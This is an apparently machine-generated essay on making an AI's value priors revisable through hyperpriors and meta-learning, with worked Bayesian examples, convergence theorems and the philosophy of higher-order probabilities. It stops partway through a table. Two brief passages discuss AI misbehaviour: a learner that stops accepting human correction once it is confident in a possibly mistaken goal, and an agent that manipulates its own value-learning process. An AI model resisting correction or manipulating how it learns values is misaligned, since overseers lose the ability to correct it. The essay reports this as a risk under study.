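# Hyperpriors and meta-learning as ways to make an AI's value priors revisable

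## Priors, update rules and what it would mean to revise them

Value learning is the branch of AI research that studies systems that infer what people want from evidence such as choices, ratings, corrections or ordinary behaviour, instead of pursuing a goal that a programmer has written down. Someone has to supply such a system with a list of possible accounts of what people value, a probability for each, and a procedure for updating those probabilities on evidence. If these starting assumptions are poor, the system may learn slowly or assign high probability to a false account. Researchers have therefore asked whether a system could learn its starting assumptions too, using hyperpriors and meta-learning, two techniques from statistics and machine learning.

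Most of this work represents what a person values by a reward function, a numerical score over situations or actions. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) traces the field to papers from 1998 and 2000, and gives as its motive that writing a reward function by hand may become extremely hard as tasks grow more complex. In a related setup, the assistance game, a person and a machine share one reward but only the person knows what it depends on, so the machine estimates the person's values through interaction.

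### One user, two kinds of answer

For example, an assistant might draft two versions of each reply, one blunt and one gentle, and let the user pick. The designer assumes two types of user. Blunt types pick the blunt version 80% of the time, and gentle types pick it 20% of the time. Before the user has picked anything, the assistant assigns a probability of 0.2 to the user being a blunt type.

The user picks a blunt reply. Each type's new probability is proportional to its old probability times how often that type picks a blunt reply. This product is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for the blunt type and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for the gentle type, so each now has a probability of 0.5. After a second blunt pick, the products are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The blunt type's probability is now 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8, up from 0.2 before the first pick.

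This is an application of Bayes' theorem. Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025) give the standard names for its parts in *The Bayesian Way*. The prior is the probability of each hypothesis before the data, and the likelihood is how probable each hypothesis makes the data. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one gives the posterior. The posterior after one click is the prior for the next.

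Three choices stood behind the numbers before the user clicked. The value prior is the set of probabilities that a learner gives to the candidate accounts of what people value before it sees evidence, here 0.2 and 0.8. The update rule is the procedure by which evidence changes a learner's probabilities or parameters, here Bayes' theorem. And the human model is the assumption that links what people do or say to what they value, here the 80% and the 20%. Under other choices the same two clicks lead elsewhere:

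| Starting choices | Blunt type after one blunt pick | After two |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Prior of 0.01 for the blunt type | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Prior of 0 for the blunt type | 0 | 0 |
| Human model of 60% and 40% | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Jeffrey's rule, with 90% confidence in each pick | 0.46 | 0.71 |

The row of zeros is the most restrictive. Multiplying zero by anything leaves zero, so even a thousand blunt picks would not change it. Statisticians call the possibilities with a probability above zero the support of the prior, and updating by Bayes' theorem cannot raise the probability of anything outside it.

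The last row replaces the update rule. Bayes' theorem treats the user's pick as certain, but the user may have made it by mistake. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for uncertain evidence. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (Wu, 2026) retells his example of someone who looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight and comes away with new probabilities for green, blue and violet, but isn't certain of any of them. Jeffrey's rule updates the person's other beliefs to fit those new probabilities.

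*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) uses a flight-booking task from *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, 2025). In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights, then sees which one the user preferred. Each flight has a departure time, a duration, a number of stops and a price. The user's preferences are four weights, one per feature, each set to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, so there are at most 625 kinds of user. The user always chooses the flight with the highest weighted sum. An ideal Bayesian assistant updates its probabilities over the possible weights after every round.

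Tsvilodub and colleagues compared language models with that ideal assistant. A model trained on the ideal assistant's recommendations agreed with it 84% of the time on new cases. A model trained on the users' actual choices agreed 69% of the time, and the untrained model did little better than the one in three expected by chance. These figures measure agreement with the Bayesian assistant, so a high score means that a model has adopted that assistant's way of reasoning, including its starting assumptions. Unstated assumptions also act as priors, even if nobody chose them. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* reports that language models without such training often use crude shortcuts, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

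### Why the starting choices matter for a powerful system

A bad prior does little lasting harm in a commercial chatbot, because users complain and an engineer corrects it. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2025) argues that a fixed account of human values is often adequate for what he calls tool systems, which have a bounded task and someone monitoring them from outside. He argues that it becomes a safety problem in autonomous systems, because their abilities outgrow the account and their own activity changes the world its designers wrote it for.

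If designers expect a powerful system to keep correcting its own values with little human control, it can make only the corrections that its prior, update rule and human model allow. *Moral uncertainty*, Yudkowsky's encyclopedia entry on AI alignment, describes an agent whose goal gives eating cake a value of €8 in worlds where Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy and €10 in worlds where he did not. The agent is uncertain what cake is worth, so it has a reason to study political history, but it has no reason to ask whether political history is the right thing to study, because a fixed higher-level function determines what counts as the correct answer.

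A system that is uncertain about its goal has a reason to accept correction from people as long as it expects them to know something about the goal that it doesn't. It loses that reason once it has learned everything it expects to learn. Whether this does harm depends on the prior and the model of human behavior that its designers chose at the start. If the prior gave real weight to what people value and that model was sound, the loss may be harmless, because the system will have learned roughly the right goal. If not, it will act on a mistake and have no reason to let people stop it.

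Learning values has a further complication that learning about flights or the weather does not. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) points out that an agent already has values while it is learning new ones, and that its present values can affect how willing it is to learn and whether it tries to manipulate the process. He finds a full solution for agents that work with probability distributions over utility functions (which do the same job here as reward functions), but allows that this design may be too restrictive.

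### Two proposed remedies

A hyperprior is a probability distribution over hyperparameters, the unknown quantities that determine which prior applies. For example, the designer of an assistant that serves thousands of people may not know what share of them are blunt types. That share is a hyperparameter, and the designer might give a probability of one half to a share of 0.1 and one half to a share of 0.3. For the first user, this is equivalent to an ordinary prior with a share of 0.2, the average of the two. But each user's picks are also evidence about the share, so the assistant's prior for its thousandth user can reflect the 999 before. Hyperpriors can also be used with priors of other shapes. Sosa and colleagues work through a bell-shaped prior whose centre and width are hyperparameters with known values. The width controls how much evidence it takes to shift the prior. When each observation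 has a variance of 1, a prior with a variance of 0.1 weighs as much as ten observations. Under a hyperprior, the data would help to determine that weight.

Meta-learning trains a system on many tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones. In the example, each task would be one simulated user. The learner sees a few picks and predicts the next, and an outer process, the meta-learner, adjusts the learner according to how well it predicted across all the users. Training leaves the learner with a way of responding to picks that serves as both its prior and its update rule, without anyone writing down 0.2 or Bayes' theorem. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes the general pattern as two levels of loss (a measure of error or failure). The outer loss is slow and wasteful but tied to real outcomes, such as death or bankruptcy, and it trains and constrains an inner loss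 that is fast but may be misguided. In an AI system, the designer still picks what the outer process optimises, which tasks it uses and how it searches.

### Three meanings of "revisable"

In the weakest sense, a system's values are revisable if probability can shift among possibilities already under consideration. The move from 0.2 to 0.8 was a revision in this sense. Wu points out that conditioning on evidence changes the probabilities over a fixed set of events, but doesn't add events to the set or determine what the events in it mean. Current theory often keeps to this limit by design. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), the person's preferences can change from round to round, but they all belong to a given set, and the whole sequence is fixed before play begins.

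A stronger requirement is that the system can add possibilities that were not on the list. Some users want blunt answers about their code and gentle ones about their health. If such a user alternates between the two, each gentle pick cancels a blunt one, and the assistant returns to 0.2 after every pair. However many times the user clicks, the assistant keeps treating them as probably a gentle type who often picks oddly. Philosophers call this problem limited awareness, and it is the subject of Steele and Stefansson's *Beyond Uncertainty*. One family of methods, open-minded Bayesianism, reserves some probability for a catch-all, "none of the above", and gives part of it to each new hypothesis that someone proposes. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that a well-known version loses the usual guarantee that a learner will converge on the true hypothesis, and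 offers another that keeps a form of it. Even then, someone or something has to propose the new hypothesis. Spizzirri thinks value learning has a deeper omission: assistance games can represent uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but not about whether people have utility functions at all.

The system might also change how it interprets evidence. *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction* (2019) describes a robot that does some of this. Earlier robots assumed that a person teaches in one particular way. This one assigns probabilities to several teaching strategies and learns by considering what an action would mean under each. The research agenda *Learning Normativity* calls for a broader ability, reinterpretable feedback, which would let a system discover that someone's feedback gets worse just before lunch, or that "weird"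 sometimes means "unusual" and sometimes "bad".

Suppose the assistant gives equal probability to two human models. In one, users pick as described above. In the other, they are careless and pick at random whatever their type. After one blunt pick, the probability that the user is the blunt type is 0.32, instead of the 0.5 it would be under the first model alone. After two, it is 0.43 instead of 0.8. The probability that the user is careless rises from 0.5 to 0.61, because a blunt pick is surprising from someone who is probably gentle. The assistant has therefore learned about the reliability of its evidence as well as about the user. It could do so only because the designer had listed carelessness as a possibility, and its update rule, Bayes' theorem, did not change.

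The following sections compare seven attempts to make values revisable on three points: whether probability can move among listed possibilities, whether new possibilities can enter, and whether the meaning of evidence can change.

### The dispute over extra levels

Critics hold that each new level only moves the fixed choice up. In the example, a designer who no longer fixes 0.2 has fixed the even split between 0.1 and 0.3. Spizzirri makes this argument about meta-preferences, meaning preferences about how to settle conflicts between values. He says these are also values that people disagree about, so the series of levels either ends in an arbitrary choice or never ends. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Meta-rules for (narrow) value learning are still unsolved*, made the more practical complaint that nobody had proposed a satisfactory rule for learning values or a workable rule for learning that rule.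 A designer cannot simply treat signals from people as the truth, because people make mistakes and an AI's actions can interfere with the signal. A learned rule might also do well in development and fail later. His example of a rule that works only on a small scale is "something good happened if the humans smiled".

Those who defend the extra levels accept that something stays fixed, but think adding them is still worthwhile. Even *Learning Normativity*, which grants that every added level leaves a new specification problem, holds that each one seems to gain something. Wu points to 2007 work by Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum, in which a hierarchical model learned from several categories how much their members tend to vary, and applied this to a new category. The prior for one task can thus come from evidence in earlier tasks. Wu regards this as genuine learning and rejects the charge that it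 is an arbitrary prior under another name, though she adds that the model's objects, categories and features already had their meanings when the learning began.

Much of the disagreement is about whether a mistake in a hyperprior does less damage than a mistake in a prior. A designer who wrongly fixes the share of blunt users at 0.2 will misjudge every new user in the same way. If the designer instead spreads probability over many possible shares, users' clicks can correct a mistaken spread, provided that it includes something close to the true share and that the human model is right about what the clicks mean.

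## A hyperprior over what people value

A program that learns values from several people's behaviour needs some assumption about how much one person reveals about the next. Assuming that everyone wants the same thing averages real differences away, while treating each person as a separate problem makes no use of what was learned from the others. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, proposed a middle course that was an early form of the hyperprior remedy. Their program takes in a number of demonstrations, each a record of the situations an agent passed through and the actions it took. Every demonstration has its own unknown reward function and its own unknown policy, or rule for choosing actions. The demonstrations may come from one person doing several tasks, or from several people who do the same task with different preferences. The designer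 puts a hyperprior over possible priors on rewards and policies, rather than fixing one prior, and all the demonstrations together shift the hyperprior's probabilities.

### Two ways to connect reward and behaviour

In the multitask reward-policy model, each demonstrator has a reward function that divides a fixed total of reward among the possible situations, and a policy that depends on that function. In situation s, the demonstrator takes action a with probability proportional to exp(c × Q(s, a)). Q(s, a) is the total reward expected from taking a and acting perfectly afterwards, with later rewards counting for less, and c measures how reliably the demonstrator takes the better action. If Q is 0.5 higher for one of two actions, a demonstrator with c = 2 takes that action 73% of the time, and one with c = 8 takes it 98% of the time.

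The hyperprior covers both the distribution of reward functions and the distribution of c. The simplest algorithm draws many candidate priors from the hyperprior. From each candidate, it draws a reward function and a value of c for each demonstration, then computes how probable the whole set of demonstrations is given those draws. It gives more weight to candidates that make the demonstrations more probable.

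Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf found this formula for behaviour awkward and hard to justify, so they also built a multitask policy optimality model. It first infers a policy from the behaviour, without reference to reward, and then works back to the reward functions. The designer supplies a prior over how far the policy falls short of the best one. For any shortfall ε, the model spreads probability over all the reward functions under which the policy comes within ε of the best.

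For a finite list of reward functions with values between 0 and 1, they proved that K sampled policies keep the expected error in the estimated values below

(2 + ½√(ln K)) / ((1 − γ)√K)

where γ is the discount factor, the rate at which later rewards lose weight. With γ = 0.95 and K = 10,000 the bound is about 0.70, on a scale that runs up to 20. This is a bound on the error of the computation. It takes the learner's own posterior as correct, so it offers no protection if the hyperprior was bad.

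### How the two models did

The experiments used simulated demonstrators, and one set used a short chain of states, a standard small test problem. With ten demonstrations in total, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf compared the reward-policy model with a program that simply imitates the demonstrators, on 1, 2, 5 and 10 tasks. The model's advantage grew with the number of tasks. In single-task tests on a five-state chain with plenty of data, the policy optimality model consistently beat the imitation program, while the sampling algorithm for the reward-policy model converged slowly.

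Another experiment used randomly generated decision problems, with one 50-step demonstration per task and results averaged over 100 runs. It mainly compared the hierarchical model with the same researchers' earlier "flat" model, which assumes that all the demonstrations share one reward function. On 20 tasks, with c from 2 to 8, the flat model could recover rewards that led to better policies than the demonstrators' own, and the hierarchical model clearly did better still. As the number of tasks rose, the hierarchical model's advantage grew and the flat model slowly got worse.

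The test favoured the learner because the simulator drew each task's rewards from the kind of hierarchy the learner assumed, and the demonstrators followed the learner's formula for behaviour. People's values may not come from such a hierarchy, and their behaviour may not follow that formula. The learner could revise its probabilities for reward functions and for priors over them. It could also revise its probabilities for values of c, and so learn something about how far to trust its evidence. It could not add reward functions from outside the chosen family or change the designers' formula linking reward to behaviour.

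### Why a finite hierarchy collapses

Critics of extra levels have a theorem on their side. Write θ for what the learner wants to know (here, people's values), h for the hyperparameter and x for the evidence. The designer supplies the hyperprior p(h), and for each h the prior p(θ | h) that applies if h is true. Averaging over h gives an ordinary prior:

p(θ) = ∫ p(θ | h) p(h) dh

Suppose that the evidence depends on h only through θ. In the example of the assistant with blunt and gentle replies, this means that a user's community affects their clicks only by affecting their values. The hierarchy then gives the evidence the probability

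p(x) = ∫∫ p(x | θ) p(θ | h) p(h) dh dθ = ∫ p(x | θ) p(θ) dθ

because p(x | θ) does not contain h and can move outside the inner integral. A learner with the single prior p(θ) and no hyperprior gives the evidence exactly this probability. The posteriors agree too. Averaging the hierarchy's posterior over h gives

∫ p(x | θ) p(θ | h) p(h) dh / p(x) = p(x | θ) p(θ) / p(x)

and the right-hand side is Bayes' theorem for the single prior. So the two learners make the same predictions before the evidence and after any amount of it.

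With more levels, the proof starts at the top. If h₂ determines the distribution of h₁, then ∫ p(h₁ | h₂) p(h₂) dh₂ is an ordinary distribution over h₁, and the hierarchy has lost a level. Repeating the step removes any finite number of them. (An endless series has no top to start from and needs separate treatment.)

### One prior over everybody

The proof seems to make the hyperprior pointless, since the designer could have written down p(θ) directly. But in a system that serves many people, θ is not one person's values. It is the whole list θ₁, …, θ_N, and the hierarchy collapses into one joint prior over that list:

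p(θ₁, …, θ_N) = ∫ p(θ₁ | h) × … × p(θ_N | h) p(h) dh

This generally differs from the product of N separate priors. Because the learner does not know h, each user's behaviour is evidence about h and therefore about the other users. If it knew h, one user's behaviour would provide no information about another's.

Suppose the assistant's users all belong to one of two communities, A or B, and the designer gives each a probability of 0.5. Each user has a personal rate of choosing blunt replies, and these rates follow a Beta(8, 2) distribution in A and a Beta(2, 8) in B. A Beta(a, b) distribution covers rates between 0 and 1, with a and b acting as counts of blunt and gentle picks. Its mean is a / (a + b), and each new pick by a user adds one to the matching count for that user. The average rate is therefore 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B, and the assistant predicts that any user's first pick will be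 blunt with probability 0.5.

After one user picks a blunt reply, the probability of A rises to 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8. The prediction for a different user, who has not clicked on anything, becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

The collapsed joint prior gives the same number without referring to which community is the real one. The probability that two users both pick blunt replies is 0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.34. Dividing by 0.5, the probability that the first user picks a blunt reply, gives 0.68. Averaging over h removes it from the formula but leaves the two users' choices correlated.

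If the designer instead gives each user a separate copy of the averaged prior, half Beta(8, 2) and half Beta(2, 8), data from other users no longer affects the prediction for the new user, which stays at 0.5. At the other extreme, a designer could assume that all users share one rate, much as the flat model of Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf has a single reward function.

| Assumption about users, after one blunt pick | Same user's next pick | New user's first pick |
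|---|---|---|
| Separate priors | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Hierarchy, or its collapsed joint prior | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| One rate shared by everyone | 0.71 | 0.71 |

All three assistants give the same probabilities for any single user, both at the start and after any number of that user's clicks. They differ only in what they carry over to other people, shown in the last column, so a test on one user would not show what the hierarchy contributes.

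### Pearl on probabilities of probabilities

Philosophers and computer scientists had argued about the same collapse decades earlier, under the name of higher-order probabilities. They asked whether a reasoner needs probabilities about its own probabilities to express doubt. Most people would give a coin from their pocket a 50% chance of landing heads, and many would say the same of a coin made in a gambler's basement, but they would be much less sure of the second figure.

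Pearl, in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (1987), starts from the difficulty of saying what such a doubt could refer to. Once the coin has landed, the probability of heads is one or zero, and no observation can show that 50% was the right figure beforehand. Some people picture nature as running a two-stage lottery, which draws a distribution from an urn and then an outcome from that distribution. But a rational person who believes in this lottery will bet on a single outcome exactly as they would if they believed in an equivalent one-stage lottery.

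Pearl takes his solution from the statistician Bruno de Finetti. On this view, being unsure of a probability means knowing of other events that are fairly likely and would change it substantially if true. Pearl lists three possibilities for the gambler's coin: it is fair (80%), loaded to land heads 60% of the time (10%), or loaded to land heads 40% of the time (10%). The average is 50%, as for the ordinary coin, but it could move to 60% or 40%. These are ordinary claims about a coin, so a first-order model that contains them already determines how firm its 50% is and needs no second kind of probability.

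In another of his examples, a defective machine produces 49% double-headed coins, 49% double-tailed coins and 2% fair ones. The first toss of a coin from this machine has a 50% chance of heads. If it lands heads, the chance of heads on the second toss rises to 99%, whereas for a coin known to be fair it would still be 50%. If the two tosses give one head and one tail, the coin is certainly fair, so the chance of heads on the next toss returns to 50%.

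Kyburg, in *Higher Order Probabilities* (1987), reached a similar result through betting. A reasoner's probability for an event must equal the average of the probabilities it considers possible, weighted by their second-order probabilities. Otherwise the reasoner would have to bet against itself, and an opponent could exploit it. He concluded that second-order probabilities add nothing conceptually to a joint distribution, though he allowed that they might make computation easier. He also noted that many joint distributions share the same separate distributions for their parts, so keeping only the parts may lose information, as in the table above. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017), in *Fading Foundations*, accept Pearl's point that second-order probabilities are dispensable, but hold that they are consistent and that the same is true of every finite order.

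If Pearl is right, a machine with a hyperprior has ordinary uncertainty about facts, such as which community its users belong to, rather than a special kind of doubt about its values. It can then revise its value prior only as far as its designers wrote such facts into the model. Kyburg's practical concession still matters a good deal when there are many users. A full table of joint probabilities for 20 users, each either blunt or gentle, has more than a million entries. A hierarchy with two communities needs three numbers: the probability of community A and the share of blunt users in each community.

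### What personalised systems do with the idea now

Work on personalising language models uses the hierarchy mainly to handle new users. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) gives a formula in which the posterior equals the prior before a user's first choice, so everything the system assumes about a new user comes from the prior. The prior can come from data on other users, if there are any.

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) uses such data to learn how preferences correlate across a population. The system can then use an answer about one criterion to update its predictions about all the others, without a table of every possible combination. *P-GenRM* (2026) groups users' preferences into clusters and trains the cluster centres to serve as priors for people who have given little feedback. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference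 Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) represents each user as a distribution in a shared preference space. The system infers the distribution's position and width from a small set of the user's past choices, so it can represent how little it knows about that user.

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf distinguished two ways of learning a prior from many people. Empirical Bayes uses the single prior that best fits the data. Hierarchical Bayes, which they chose, keeps probabilities over many priors. After a single blunt pick in the example with two communities, empirical Bayes would select community A and predict 0.8 for the next user, while hierarchical Bayes would predict 0.68. With thousands of earlier users, the two methods would nearly agree, so empirical Bayes, which is simpler, is attractive to anyone with a large log of past sessions.

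*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) is close to the simpler method. Its system, CODuel, asks each user to choose within pairs and fits a mixture of bell curves to the preferences of users who have finished their sessions. This mixture becomes the prior for the next user and stays fixed until that user's session ends. As one safeguard, part of the mixture spreads out equally in every direction, which keeps some probability for users unlike any so far. As another, CODuel runs a second learner that studies each user alone, and it uses the population prior to select pairs only while that prior predicts completed users' choices better than the second learner does. In the table's terms, CODuel uses evidence to choose between the middle row and the top one.

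*Co-Exploration and Co-Exploitation via Shared Structure in Multi-Task Bandits* (2025) is the work most similar to the 2011 design. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options and sees only the reward of the option it chose. The paper's system keeps a probability distribution over models of the whole population's rewards and updates it after each interaction with any user. It assumes that users are independent given the population model, as in the community example.

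So the lower levels have become much richer since 2011, but the designer still chooses the family of possible populations. CODuel's second safeguard is the more unusual one, because it allows for the possibility that the population prior is harmful.

### When evidence corrects a bad hyperprior

Suppose the users belong to community A, but the designer gave A a probability of only 0.001. Each blunt pick by a new user multiplies the odds of A by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Five such picks multiply the odds by 1,024, which raises the probability of A to about 0.51. After ten, it is above 0.999.

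These picks are stronger evidence for A because they come from different people. Five blunt picks by one user raise the probability of A only to 0.12, because that user could be an unusual member of B. It is much less likely that five different users are all unusual members of B.

Mistakes of this kind take little data to correct. If the starting probability is a thousand times smaller, only about five more blunt picks are needed to make up the difference, so ten in a row would bring odds of one in a million to about even. Real users from A would pick gentle replies a fifth of the time, and each gentle pick divides the odds by 4, so it would typically take about 17 users for blunt picks to outnumber gentle ones by ten.

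If A starts with probability zero, it is outside the hyperprior's support, and data from any number of users can't raise that probability. The assistant can still learn about individuals. If someone picks 20 blunt replies in a row, their predicted rate rises from 0.2 to 22/30, or 0.73. But the predicted rate for every new user still starts at 0.2, however many earlier users have shown that 0.2 is wrong for this population.

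A hyperprior can also fail when it gives both listed communities a nonzero probability. Suppose the users come from a third community, in which the average rate is 0.5, and each of them picks once. Blunt and gentle picks shift the odds between A and B by the same factor in opposite directions, but they rarely balance exactly. After 1,000 users, there is roughly a three in four chance that one kind of pick leads by at least ten, and a lead of ten means odds of more than a million to one. The assistant will then be almost certain of A or of B, and will predict about 0.8 or about 0.2 for the next user. Separate priors would have correctly predicted 0.5. The hierarchy does worse than separate priors here, and more data won't fix this unless the missing community is added.

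### When different priors converge

Two designers who disagree about the hyperprior may hope that evidence will settle the matter. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 when it does. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* states the theorem for two learners, P and Q, who watch the same endless stream of data. P dominates Q if every event with zero probability under P also has zero probability under Q. If so, then with probability one according to Q, their predictions merge, meaning that their largest disagreement about any future event, including events that concern the whole remaining stream, shrinks to zero. If Q also dominates P, this happens with probability one according to both. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, explain the two-sided condition as the learners agreeing on which events are possible.

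Two designers who start A at 0.5 and 0.001 meet the condition in both directions, so both can expect their assistants to end up with the same predictions. A third designer starts A at zero. The others' priors dominate hers, because they give positive probability to everything hers does. All three assistants converge if the users come from B, but if the users come from A, hers never converges with the other two. The theorem still guarantees her convergence "with probability one", but that probability is calculated from her own prior, which rules out A.

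The condition can also fail when both learners' priors allow for the true rate. One learner might be certain that a user's rate of blunt picks is exactly 0.7, while another spreads probability smoothly over all rates from 0 to 1. The first gives probability one to the long-run share of blunt picks being exactly 0.7, and the second gives it probability zero. The second learner therefore does not dominate the first, and their probabilities for the whole future never merge, even though their predictions for the next click converge if 0.7 is right. Two smooth priors that cover the whole range do satisfy the condition.

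The theorem is about predictions of behaviour, so learners who agree on every future click can still disagree about what the user values if two accounts of those values lead to the same clicks.

### A prior that never settles

If a learner chooses among finitely many hypotheses that make different predictions about independent observations, and gives the true one a positive prior probability, evidence will eventually single it out. This guarantee can fail when the unknown is an entire distribution. In *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, Diaconis and Freedman (1986) gave what they called fairly natural counterexamples, in which a Bayesian estimate does not converge on the truth.

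*The second coming of Cauchy*, a blog post, describes the set-up of one of them. Each observation is an unknown quantity θ plus an error. The learner gives θ a standard bell-shaped prior centred on zero. The error distribution is also unknown, so the learner gives it a Dirichlet process prior, a common choice for unknown distributions. Under this prior, each new error either repeats an earlier one exactly or is a new draw from a fixed distribution, here the Cauchy, which resembles a bell curve with much heavier tails.

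To see how this can go wrong in value learning, take θ to be how much a person likes some answer, and let the true value be 1. The person's ratings are off by exactly one point every time, upwards and downwards equally often, so they are all 0 or 2. Anyone who averaged the ratings would soon get close to 1. For the Bayesian learner, every rating after the first 0 and the first 2 is a repeat. Repeats carry information about how often each error recurs, but under this prior they carry none about θ. So once both ratings have appeared, the posterior over θ stays proportional to

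exp(−θ²/2) / ((1 + θ²)(1 + (2 − θ)²))

for good. Its mean is about 0.43, and it is the same after ten ratings as after ten million. A learner that also assumed, correctly, that the errors are symmetric about zero would escape here, because a single size of error then explains both ratings if θ is 1. But the failure does not come from a zero in the prior, which gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth, however small.

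In a discussion printed with Diaconis and Freedman's paper, Andrew Barron blamed the choice of prior, arguing that the Dirichlet is a poor one because it makes the data exponentially less probable than simpler models do. That is a reasonable defence of Bayesian methods in general, but it makes whoever selects the prior responsible for choosing a good one, and the Dirichlet process was a standard choice.

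An earlier result is more troubling for hyperpriors. Freedman and Diaconis (1983), in *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case*, studied learners who sample from an unknown distribution over the whole numbers. The posterior always converges on the truth if the prior belongs to a class called tail-free. But it may fail to converge on the truth if the learner mixes a tail-free prior with a single fixed distribution, or mixes infinitely many tail-free priors. A hyperprior is a mixture of priors, so a designer who has checked each prior separately still has to check the mixture.

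## An endless series of probabilities about probabilities

The proof that a hierarchy of priors collapses into a single prior starts from the top level, so it does not directly cover a hierarchy with no top. Such a hierarchy might seem to avoid the critics' charge that each new level only moves the fixed choice up, because no designer ever has to make the last choice. But most philosophers who considered an endless hierarchy saw it as a threat. They worried that someone who doubts every probability, including the probabilities of the doubts themselves, would end up with no usable probability.

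### Hume, Savage and Rescher

In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, written in the 1730s, David Hume argued that a person who makes a probable judgement should allow for the chance that they judged badly. This allowance is also a judgement that may be wrong, so it needs a further allowance, and so on. Hume thought that each allowance weakens the original judgement until "nothing of the original probability" remains. If each one multiplies the probability by 0.9, for example, fifty of them reduce it to about 0.005.

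*Hume's Pivotal Argument* (2018) points out that for Hume, zero means an absence of belief rather than certainty that the claim is false. It also disputes his assumption that reason obliges people to keep reflecting on their own reliability.

In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage raised a different worry, that once a theory allows probabilities of probabilities, there is no natural place to stop. He thought an endless hierarchy would be very hard to interpret and would make the theory less realistic. He preferred to do without second-order probabilities.

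In *Infinite Regress* (2010), Nicholas Rescher imagined someone who can say only that the probability of a claim is 0.9, that the probability of this statement is 0.9, and so on without end. He held that this person would know "effectively nothing" about the original claim, because nobody can assess probabilities without some fact that is more than probable. In *An Endless Hierarchy of Probabilities* (2011), Peijnenburg and Atkinson treat Hume, Savage and Rescher all as critics of radical probabilism, the view that every factual claim is merely probable.

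### What the arithmetic gives

Atkinson and Peijnenburg answer all three with the rule of total probability. Let q be the claim that a certain user prefers blunt replies. Let A₁ be the statement that the probability of q is 0.9, A₂ the statement that the probability of A₁ is 0.9, and so on. (Strictly, each level needs its own probability function, because anyone who simply asserts A₁ is treating it as certain.) The rule is

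P(q) = P(q | A₁) P(A₁) + P(q | not A₁) P(not A₁)

Rescher's description supplies one of the two conditional probabilities, P(q | A₁) = 0.9. It leaves out the probability of q if A₁ is false. Atkinson and Peijnenburg set this at 0.3 for the sake of argument and use the same two numbers, or links, at every level. The rule then becomes

P(q) = 0.9 P(A₁) + 0.3 (1 − P(A₁)) = 0.3 + 0.6 P(A₁)

If A₁ has a probability of 0.9, q has a probability of 0.84. But A₁ has that probability only if A₂ is certain. If A₂ has a probability of 0.9, A₁ drops to 0.84 and q drops to 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.84 = 0.804. With one more level of doubt, q drops to 0.7824.

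The decreases get smaller each time, and the reason is easy to see from the number 0.75. If A₁ has a probability of 0.75, so does q, because 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.75. Subtracting 0.75 from both sides of the rule gives

P(q) − 0.75 = 0.6 × (P(A₁) − 0.75)

so each level multiplies the distance from 0.75 by 0.6. A top level of 0.9 starts 0.15 away. After n links, therefore,

P(q) = 0.75 + 0.15 × 0.6ⁿ

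and the probability tends to 0.75 as n grows. Any other starting value at the top leads to the same limit.

Hume's argument is a special case, because multiplying by 0.9 at each step assumes that q has no chance of being true if A₁ is false. Atkinson and Peijnenburg point out that Hume left out the term for that possibility. If each statement has probability α when the one above it is true and β when the one above it is false, then as the series grows, the probability of q approaches β / (1 − α + β), which is zero only if β is zero.

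Hume was still partly right, however, if by zero he meant an absence of belief. When α is 0.9 and β is 0.1, the limit is 0.5, so the reasoner leans neither way. Rescher was also partly right, because his string of 0.9s does not determine the probability of q unless β is also given. When α is 0.9, the limit can be anything from 0 to 0.9 depending on β.

### When the top stops mattering

The links need not be the same at every level. Write αₙ and βₙ for the links at level n, with αₙ greater than βₙ, and γₙ for the difference between them. Applying the rule of total probability repeatedly gives

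P(q) = β₀ + γ₀β₁ + γ₀γ₁β₂ + … + γ₀γ₁…γₘ P(top)

The top level appears only in the last term, so its influence vanishes if the product of the γs tends to zero. If every γ lies strictly between 0 and 1, this happens exactly when the shortfalls, 1 − γₙ, add up to infinity. Atkinson and Peijnenburg describe the exceptions as hierarchies whose links approach 1 and 0 faster than 1/n approaches zero. The top level still has influence in such a hierarchy because the statements come close to implying one another.

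In one of their exceptions, the shortfalls are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. These add up to a finite number, and the product of the γs tends to one half. With the lower links they chose, the probability of q is about 0.375 if the top level is zero and about 0.875 if it is one, however many levels separate the top from q.

Even when the influence does vanish, it can take a very long time. The table shows the probability of q for the two most extreme choices at the top.

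| Links between q and the top | Links of 0.9 and 0.3: top at 0 / top at 1 | Links of 0.999 and 0.001: top at 0 / top at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 / 0.900 | 0.001 / 0.999 |
| 10 | 0.745 / 0.752 | 0.010 / 0.990 |
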